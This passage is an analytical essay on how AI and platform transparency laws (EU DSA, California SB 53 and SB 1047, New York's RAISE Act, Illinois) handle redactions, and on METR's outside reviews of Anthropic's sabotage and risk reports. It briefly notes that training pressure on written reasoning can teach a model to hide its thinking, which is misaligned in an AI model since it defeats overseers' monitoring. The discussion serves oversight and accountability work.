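When O'Reilly asked what happens if the Commission finds redactions excessive, the Commission repeated its guidance that it "may" treat them as an infringement and gave no example of having done so. The Commission cited an investigation as its reason for withholding X's report. Its 2026 reply lists the provisions at issue in that investigation, which cover the assessment and reduction of systemic risks and the handling of reports of illegal content. Article 42 is not among them. In December 2025, the Commission fined X for breaches that predate its redacted reports. This was the first fine for non-compliance with the Act, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*, and X appealed against it in February 2026.

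These records therefore contain no public challenge to a redaction under Article 42(5). They don't rule out a challenge to another platform's redactions, or a private exchange in which officials persuaded a company to restore a few lines. After such an exchange, an outsider would see at most a new version of the file.

On 4 December 2024, less than three weeks after O'Reilly's preliminary view, the Commission made access harder for future applicants by adopting internal rules that presume documents from Digital Services Act procedures to be confidential. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* notes that no court had established such a presumption for the Act. The environmental law group ClientEarth (2025) sued the Commission over the rules in September 2025, when another case, by De Capitani and others, was already before the General Court.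 Anjinho declined to take a position on the rules until the court had ruled. The *Batchelor* judgment did not settle the question, because the court upheld the refusal in that case on the ground that disclosure would have harmed pending litigation.

Fanta's name is not on the Commission's list of access cases brought against it in 2025. The usual two-month limit for challenging the June 2024 refusal in court had passed before he went to the Ombudsman. He could file a new request for the redacted passages, but under the new rules he would have to prove an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission has already classed scrutiny of a platform's compliance as a private interest.

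## California's SB 53: developers redact and explain to the public

In California, a developer that redacts one of its safety documents must explain the redaction in the published version. This lets the public dispute the developer's reason, whereas under the EU's Digital Services Act only regulators receive the explanation. But California's law gives no official a right to see the redacted text, which makes the reason hard to check.

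Governor Gavin Newsom approved the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model above the computing threshold that Illinois later adopted. "Large" frontier developers, which also exceed the same revenue threshold as in Illinois, have extra duties.

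SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. In this report, large developers must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

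The developer writes all these documents, so the redaction clause covers what a company removes from its own documents. It matters for audits because Illinois has since applied the same wording to an auditor's report.

### What the redaction clause permits and requires

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer that redacts anything must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in any published version, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

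Two of the grounds for redaction protect only the developer's own interests. An outside evaluator's confidential test questions are not the developer's trade secret, so the developer would need another ground to remove them, probably public safety. Commercial sensitivity is not a ground, so the developer has to leave a failed safety test in the document unless the passage also contains something the clause protects.

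SB 53 does not define "necessary", but the word limits how much the developer may remove. If a framework names the supplier of a security system, and only the name would help an attacker, the developer should on an ordinary reading remove the name and leave the rest of the sentence. The European rule depends on what the platform "considers" harmful, whereas under California's wording a court could decide for itself whether a redaction was necessary. The developer still decides first, and nobody has to approve the redaction before publication.

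Nor does SB 53 define "character and justification". "Character" presumably means the kind of information removed, and "justification" the ground for removing it and why that ground applies. Suppose that a developer removes two sentences from the part of its framework on biological weapons. The following two explanations are illustrations, not quotations from any developer. The first would probably comply with the law:

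> We removed two sentences from section 4.2 to protect public safety. They name the laboratory steps where the model helped our testers most, which would show someone trying to make a pathogen where to rely on the model. The test result and the threshold we compared it with remain in the text.

The second is vague:

> We have redacted portions of this document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and other sensitive interests.

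A biologist who read the first explanation could object that textbooks already identify the difficult steps, so the redaction was unnecessary. The second explanation makes no specific claim that a reader could dispute, and it cites "other sensitive interests", which the Act does not recognise as a ground for redaction. Even so, it may not break the law. The Act refers to the justification of "the redaction", which suggests that each redaction needs its own explanation, but unlike the European Commission's guidance, it does not state this explicitly.

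The first explanation also goes further than the Act requires, because its last sentence tells readers that the result has not been redacted. A developer can comply without saying whether a redaction is material.

The words "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction" cover cases where a full explanation would reveal the redacted information. A developer that removed a paragraph about an unpatched security hole could reasonably write only that it removed a paragraph on cybersecurity. But it could give the same short explanation after removing a paragraph in which it admitted skipping the security checks it had promised.

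The five-year rule preserves evidence for a later dispute, but the Act does not say when the five years begin. If the period starts at publication, a developer could lawfully destroy the unredacted text while people still use the model it describes.

### Leaving information out without redacting it

A developer has to explain a redaction only when it "redacts information", and it has little need to redact a document if it can decide how much detail to include. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and securing model weights. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis, contains an earlier draft that required a description "in specific detail". Under that wording, a developer that wanted to keep a detail secret would more often have had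 to write it down, redact it and explain why.

Transparency reports raise the same difficulty, because the Act requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results. A developer might reduce a 60-page assessment to three paragraphs and leave out the test on which the model did worst. This would not be redaction in the usual sense, so the developer would not have to explain the omission to readers. Its only legal risk would come from the ban on misleading statements, discussed below.

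The published framework must describe how a large developer assesses and manages the risks of using its models internally, but the public does not receive the assessments. The July draft would have made large developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions where necessary. The final Act instead requires them to send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and exempts those summaries from the state's public records law.

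SB 53's redaction clause covers only the documents that a frontier developer publishes to comply with section 22757.12, so it doesn't let the developer redact a report that an outside evaluator publishes. Because the Act doesn't give evaluators a right to publish, their contract with the developer determines whether they can publish and what the developer can redact.

The rules are less clear when a developer includes an evaluator's findings in a system card. This is the long document on a model's abilities and risks that many developers release with the model. SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a system card instead of a separate report, but does not specify whether the redaction rules then apply to the whole card or only to the parts the law requires. If they apply to the whole card, a developer that cut the evaluator's text would have to mark and explain the cut.

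The July draft would have required a large developer to disclose how much access an outside evaluator had before release, whether the evaluator was independent, and any limits on what the evaluator could tell the public or government officials. The final Act requires large developers to disclose only the "extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer can therefore report truthfully that an evaluator tested its model without mentioning that the contract let the developer remove parts of the evaluator's findings.

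The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. If such a contract barred the developer from revealing that a test had taken place, the developer could presumably leave the test out of its report without marking or explaining the omission.

### How the Attorney General could act on a bad redaction

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53's transparency rules, and only against large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also follow the redaction clause, but the Act sets no penalty for violating it.

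The Act does not list improper redaction as a separate violation. The Attorney General would probably argue that the developer had failed to publish "a compliant document", since a framework with unnecessary or unexplained redactions does not comply with section 22757.12. Good faith alone would not protect the developer from liability for this violation, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity. It is unclear whether ten improper redactions in one framework would count as ten violations or one.

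The Attorney General could also use the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether a large developer follows its framework. A redaction can make the words next to it misleading, even though it isn't itself a statement. Suppose a report reads "the safeguards blocked 95 per cent of harmful requests", and the black bar after it covers "in English, and 40 per cent in other languages". The visible words are true of requests in English, but most readers would take them to describe the safeguards in general.

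If a developer explains a redaction by saying it removed "details of test methods" when it actually removed a test result, it has arguably made a false statement about how it manages risk. The ban on such statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely and reasonably thought of the result as part of the method might be exempt.

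To challenge a redaction, the Attorney General would need to know what the developer removed. SB 53 gives the office no right to demand the unredacted version, so it would have to rely on its powers under other laws or on a whistleblower. The Act bars developers from stopping or punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the transparency rules. An employee who had read the full framework could therefore report that a redaction hid something embarrassing but harmless to publish.

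Outside evaluators lost a similar protection during the negotiations. The July draft would have barred contracts that stop an organisation which helps assess catastrophic risk from reporting violations to the Attorney General. An evaluator that had seen the unredacted text could then have reported a bad redaction despite a confidentiality agreement. A second analysis by the same committee, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and dated 11 September, lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The final Act protects only employees. This seems to make bad redactions harder to police, since an outside evaluator may be the only reader of the full document who does not depend on the developer for a salary.

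Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but an ordinary bad redaction can cost a developer more under the final Act than it could have under the July draft. The draft's $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The limit was $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk and $10,000 for an unknowing one. A developer could avoid the penalty for a first unknowing violation by correcting it within 30 days, though this rule would also have given it a good reason to restore the text quickly.

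The final Act provides only for a fine and does not let a court order the developer to restore a passage. It also does not require any official to report on redactions. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised and aggregated information about employees' reports each year, but this information need not mention redactions.

### SB 1047 and the audit California nearly required

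California came close to requiring audit reports in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted materials and written a report on the developer's compliance, including any failures to comply.

The developer, not the auditor, would have redacted and published the report. It could have made only redactions "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential. It would have sent the redacted copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full report. The bill exempted the full report from the state's public records law so that the public could not obtain it through the Attorney General.

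SB 1047 would not have required developers to explain their redactions, but it would have let the Attorney General compare the redacted and unredacted reports. SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions to the public but does not give the Attorney General a right to make that comparison. If only one of these is available, the comparison seems the better check, because the Attorney General can see that a removed sentence contains an embarrassing test result and no secret without relying on the company's explanation. But it works only if the Attorney General asks for the report and has staff who can recognise a real secret.

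SB 1047's remedies also differed. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, which might have forced a developer to restore redacted text. Civil penalties for developers mostly applied to violations that caused injury, damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that improperly redacted a report without causing any of these would probably have risked a court order but no fine.

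The bill appears to contain a drafting error. Its penalty section refers to auditors who violate the paragraph on publishing the report, but that paragraph places duties only on the developer. The drafters probably meant the next paragraph, which forbids auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes passages from his veto message, none of which criticise the audits or the redaction rules.

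### The audit clause that SB 53 lost

An audit requirement returned in July 2025, when the Assembly's privacy committee added it to SB 53 despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing market time to grow. Each year, an outside auditor would have checked whether a large developer had followed its own safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to check.

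Under this draft, the developer would have kept the auditor's report for five years, and the public would not have received even a redacted version. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" that fairly presented the outcome. The draft forbade the auditor to knowingly omit a material fact from the summary, with a penalty of up to $10,000.

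The draft therefore handled the conflict of interest differently from SB 1047. The auditor would have sent its summary directly to the Attorney General, and no clause let the developer edit it first. But the summary would have been exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General could have published only anonymised, aggregated information from it. Californians might have learned that some large developers had broken their own safety rules, but not which developers. The draft also gave the Attorney General no express right to the full report, so the office would have had to trust the auditor's choice of what to include in the summary.

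By September, lawmakers had removed the audit clause to address opponents' concerns. The committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill on standards for AI auditors, found in July 2026 that California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. It names bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots whose audit clauses lawmakers had also dropped. Several of these would have required companies to post a high-level summary of the audit online, as would a bill on automated decisions that was then still pending. Publishing a summary leads to fewer arguments over redaction than publishing a full report, but only because the summary leaves out most of the text.

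Business groups have blamed these failures on the lack of an established auditing profession. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They wanted certified auditors with a duty to protect trade secrets, and clear standards by which the public and courts could judge auditors' reports. These groups have an obvious interest in avoiding audits, but their explanation deserves some weight. A developer would have more reason to let an auditor help decide on redactions if the auditor could lose a licence for revealing a secret, and California has so far had no such licence.

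### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 required large developers to send the state a redacted copy of their safety protocol and let the Attorney General see the unredacted copy on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

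The changes to New York's RAISE Act were meant to align it with California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act. The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's redaction clause almost word for word. It adds a duty to explain redactions to the public but removes the Attorney General's right to see the unredacted protocol.

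New York kept one useful difference in its Act, which requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A New York developer that describes its security tests only in general terms is therefore more likely to break the law, so it has more reason to write out the details and openly redact the dangerous ones. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

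The transparency and reporting rules in New York's amended RAISE Act do not require an audit. The California committee described the Act as requiring independent audits in its July 2025 analysis, but it cited an earlier version of the bill than the one New York enacted.

Illinois is the exception. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state's yearly audit a significant step beyond the other two states. The table below compares the main versions.

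| Law or bill | Status | Outside audit | What the public receives | Public explanation of redactions | State's access to the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly from 2026 | Redacted audit report | Not required | Attorney General, on request |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Audit clause removed by September 2025 | Yearly from 2030 | Anonymised, aggregated audit information | No audit report to redact | Attorney General receives the auditor's summary |
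| SB 53, final | In force since January 2026 | None | Developer's own framework and transparency reports | Required | No right in the Act |
| RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | None | Developer's own framework and transparency reports | Required | No right in its transparency rules |
| Illinois Act | Signed July 2026 | Yearly from 2028 | Redacted audit report and summary | Required | Redacted report only |

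Illinois took the published audit report from SB 1047 and the explanation of redactions from SB 53, but not SB 1047's access rule. SB 1047 required developers to give the Attorney General access to the "unredacted auditor's report upon request". Illinois uses similar wording but requires access to the report "with redactions, upon request", even though the developer must already send state officials the redacted copy.

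Read literally, the Illinois access rule adds nothing. But the rule limits redactions to those "permitted under subsection (g)", and that subsection permits only necessary ones, so the Attorney General could argue that the developer must hand over any passage it redacted unnecessarily. The office would have to show that a redaction was unnecessary before it could see the redacted text, and a developer could refuse and wait for a lawsuit.

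The following year's auditor may be a more practical check. An Illinois auditor assesses compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction rules, and may see the unredacted version of anything the developer has published under the Act. The 2029 auditor could compare the 2028 audit report with its public version and record any unjustified redaction as a deviation from the law. As with European platform audits, this depends on auditors choosing to look. The developer would also decide how much of this criticism to redact from the 2029 report, though it would be hard to argue that a finding of unjustified redactions is a trade secret.

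An auditor that thinks a developer is hiding a finding without good reason has no clear way to report it sooner. The developer may impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, and the Illinois whistleblower rules, like California's, protect the developer's employees but do not mention the auditor's.

State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so the shared wording could affect developers well beyond those states. A developer will probably want to publish one framework for all three, and the nearly identical redaction clauses make that easier. Because the clauses are so similar, a court ruling in one state on what "necessary" means could also influence courts in the other two, though it would not bind them.

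### Proposals for an outside check on the full text

In mid-2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would give both the auditor and the government a larger role. The draft has no legal force. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations" to audit large frontier developers twice a year. Developers would have to give these organizations unredacted materials and access to staff and records.

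The Center would review the results and could refer a case to the Attorney General. It would also publish periodic reports on the aggregate findings. The auditor could therefore report a bad result to a regulator even if the developer preferred to keep it private, and the regulator could revoke the licence of an auditor who broke the rules. The drawback, as with California's abandoned audit clause, is that the public would not learn from aggregate findings which developer has a problem.

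Anthropic has proposed a different check. The developer would still redact its own risk report, but an independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish a review of it. The review would have to cover whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they were material. The evaluator could publish its concerns about the report and the developer's conduct during the review, as long as it did not reveal confidential information.

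This would fill a gap in SB 53, under which readers have only the developer's word that a redaction was necessary. An evaluator who had read the redacted passage could confirm that it contained a dangerous laboratory step, or warn that it contained a result that changed the report's conclusion. The developer could still leave the passage out, because under this proposal the evaluator could criticise a redaction but not reverse it.

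## METR's reviews of Anthropic: the company redacts and an outsider comments

Anthropic has been trying out this kind of check on its own risk reports since 2025. METR reads the passages that Anthropic removes and publishes an opinion on the removals, but it cannot restore any of the text. No law requires the reviews, so the two organisations set the terms themselves, and the terms have changed from one review to the next.

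### The October 2025 review

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of its sabotage risk report, along with a version showing its proposed redactions and replacement text, so METR could compare the two. Anthropic asked the team to comment publicly on the report's argument and on the redactions without revealing anything confidential. According to Anthropic (2025), it made the same request about the redactions to an internal team that stress-tests its safety work, and technical employees more broadly could read the redacted text.

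Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions by four criteria:

1. Scope: the general nature and extent of the redactions.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly.
3. Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether any redaction was material to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

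The materiality criterion covers only redactions that are material to a disagreement between the reviewer and the company. It leaves out a hidden number that is the only reason the reviewer agrees with the company, even though readers would very much want to know that number. METR went beyond the criterion and named the redactions that were material to its assessment of the report's claims.

METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of internal research. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. METR thought this was worth confirming publicly, because readers could not have ruled out unmarked omissions themselves.

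Anthropic redacted text that it said would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". METR agreed that the redacted text fell into these categories and that the details would plausibly help competitors. In each case, it judged that disclosure would do little for transparency or safety, or would even do harm.

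METR did ask for one change. Anthropic had withheld the evidence it used to rule out a dramatic difference in ability between Claude Opus 4 and either an earlier model or its successor, Opus 4.1, and METR recommended summarizing it. In response, Anthropic added that it had given METR some details about Opus 4.1 and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which measures how much computation a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. The final version doesn't include the estimate itself.

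METR considered these the only material redactions and thought they were appropriate. They matter because METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1. Readers have to trust METR's judgment that the effective-compute estimates should be redacted. They also have to trust Anthropic that the estimates were right, because METR could not directly verify them.

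### Answers that METR could not publish

METR also saw information beyond the redacted passages that the public did not. Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its assessment would depend. One was that Anthropic had not kept from METR anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities might be. Anthropic answered every item. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

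METR tried to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact these volunteers and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose beliefs were not substantially inconsistent with the company's answers. The method is sensible, but one interview provides little assurance.

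In one answer, Anthropic first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This speaks well of Anthropic's good faith, but the correction came from Anthropic's own investigation, which shows how much METR relied on that good faith.

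METR then had to submit its review to Anthropic for a check under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information, not approve the review's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review as written.

### Five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) uses the same four criteria and concerns a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time the public saw the redacted report before METR's review. Anthropic (2026) dates the report's publication to 10 February, one day before METR's formal review began, and METR did not send Anthropic its review to check until 4 March. For at least three weeks, readers had only Anthropic's assurance that the redactions were justified.

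The report had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Four footnotes cited "intellectual property protection". METR accepted the labels but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The fifth footnote cited "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security.

The distinction between intellectual property and commercial sensitivity could decide whether a redaction is lawful under a law like SB 53, which allows commercial redactions only for trade secrets. A reader who saw only the footnote and the blank space couldn't have known that the label didn't quite fit.

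METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages in full would have downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's other criticisms and sent METR the new version on 3 March. In its second review, also titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR made the same remark about the same number of redactions. The revision had apparently not satisfied METR on this point, and METR could only repeat it. METR did not identify the passage, which makes it hard for anyone else to press Anthropic about it.

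METR published both reviews and recommends the first to readers because it assesses the report as Anthropic originally submitted it (METR, 2026). Publishing both is a useful safeguard, because readers of the second alone would not have seen the faults that Anthropic corrected after METR's criticism.

### Evidence that was never in the report

The four criteria apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, not to facts that it told METR but never put in its report. During the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and it marked several criticisms as resolved or less serious because of the replies. In one case, METR had wanted further analysis of why the model now refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research. It dropped the criticism after Anthropic privately gave it "some information about the cause", but readers aren't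 told what that information was.

METR said that it had not assessed whether Anthropic should have included such information. It left more unassessed in its next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which it sent to Anthropic for clearance on 27 April. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic did not ask for comments on any specific redactions in the section, but the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit this evidence.

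The most important evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold. It gave METR the survey questions and summaries of its follow-up conversations with employees. From this material, METR learned that one employee had never directly answered the question. METR classed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

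METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. It still considered the section's evidence inadequate, and accepted the conclusion mainly because of outside evidence, such as its own tests of the model. A review limited to redactions would have missed the error, because it was in an unredacted sentence of the public version, describing a survey that only insiders could read. In this case, METR's access was more useful for checking Anthropic's summary than for checking its redactions.

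### The August 2026 report and the first heavy redactions

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The second was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR saw the private version of the report and extensive other data. The public and private versions differed on whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too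 high than too low, but also called a true factor above two "plausible". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it left out the doubt, which affects how a reader should see the risk. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

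METR published this review on 5 November 2026, together with its own study of the same question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study was closer to an audit than to an external review, because METR investigated the company itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, with about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR wrote.

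Anthropic used this right heavily. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR was entitled to disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. It opened its report with this disclosure and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

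The redactions were "relatively small" in 2025, but METR had since seen far more confidential material, so there was more to remove. Evidence of how quickly a company is improving its models is also close to what competitors most want to know. The larger redactions therefore do not prove that Anthropic had become more secretive.

Still, METR's assurance is weaker here. When a redacted passage contains a fact, such as the name of a supplier, a reviewer can confirm that it doesn't affect the conclusion. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence in November had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain about it. Another expert might interpret the evidence differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it.

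The table shows what power Anthropic had over METR's own text in each case.

| METR's publication | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the sabotage report, October 2025 | Check before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| Reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Redaction and general veto | METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how the model's training had changed |
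| Reviews of the automated research section, April 2026 | Redaction and general veto | No redactions |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Redaction and general veto | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method after feedback |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

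Even an unused veto may make a reviewer cautious. But during both reviews in early 2026, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never been published. METR said at the time that it wanted Anthropic to be able to redact its reviews but not block them. Anthropic seems to have agreed to this in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff were receiving almost the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Other evaluators' contracts differ widely on such approval rights.

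### What Anthropic's policy promises

Anthropic has written parts of this practice into Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 promises a public Risk Report every three to six months, with as few redactions as possible. It lists four grounds for redaction:

- legal obligations, including contracts with third parties;
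- intellectual property, including "other confidential business information";
- public safety;
- personal privacy.

The policy's grounds for redaction "include but are not limited to" these, so Anthropic may also redact for other reasons, which makes the list looser than SB 53's. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction but only aims to justify it briefly, and expects the justification will often be "very high-level". Vague justifications would matter less if an outsider had read the redacted passages, and the policy is stricter about outside review.

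In a full external review, at least one reviewer must receive each section of the report. Anthropic may withhold text from reviewers only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, not merely because it is sensitive. Anthropic asks for a published review within 30 days that covers the report's reasoning and the four redaction criteria METR used in 2025. It has kept the narrow wording on materiality. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

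However, Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A doubling in the rate of AI progress would cross that threshold if it were plausibly due in large part to such automation. The report must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version alone could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

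Under these conditions, the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" matters somewhat, because a company that estimates its acceleration at just under the threshold can treat outside review as optional. Anthropic makes this estimate itself. It invited METR to review the August section anyway, so the threshold made no practical difference in this case.

Insiders also judge whether a report is significantly redacted: the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's risk decisions. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could object. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an external review itself, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the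 Trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

Practice has not entirely matched the policy. Anthropic still had the right to veto the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published more than three months after this version took effect. Perhaps Anthropic did not count such a lightweight exercise as a full external review. Jurkovic and colleagues said that they had begun before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future.

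Outsiders would have little recourse if Anthropic broke these promises. Anthropic can amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Trust, as long as it publishes the change. It handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking the voluntary policy would not necessarily break the law. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That check could cover whether Anthropic marked every redaction, but not whether the redactions were wise, because it excludes substantive outcomes.

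Other developers' commitments look weaker on the public record discussed here. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt Risk Reports too, which suggests that the practice was not yet common in early 2026. The policy that promises outsiders unredacted versions only "as necessities dictate" commits its company to very little. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. None of these commitments provides for an outsider to publish a judgment on a company's redactions.

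### Whether METR is independent enough to vouch for redactions

METR's opinion is useful only if METR would publish an unfavourable one. Money seems the smaller worry, because METR is a nonprofit and Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

Anthropic's policy adds conflict-of-interest rules for any external reviewer. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also must not have family members, romantic partners or housemates at the company. The policy also warns against reviewers whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

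The word "entirely" still allows for a good deal of dependence. METR can test public models without anyone's permission, but it can't review an unredacted report unless a developer provides one. If Anthropic disliked a review, it could choose another reviewer next time, much as X replaced FTI, though it would now need the Trust's approval. METR's staff now have closer access, but they work with hardware and office space that Anthropic provides. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

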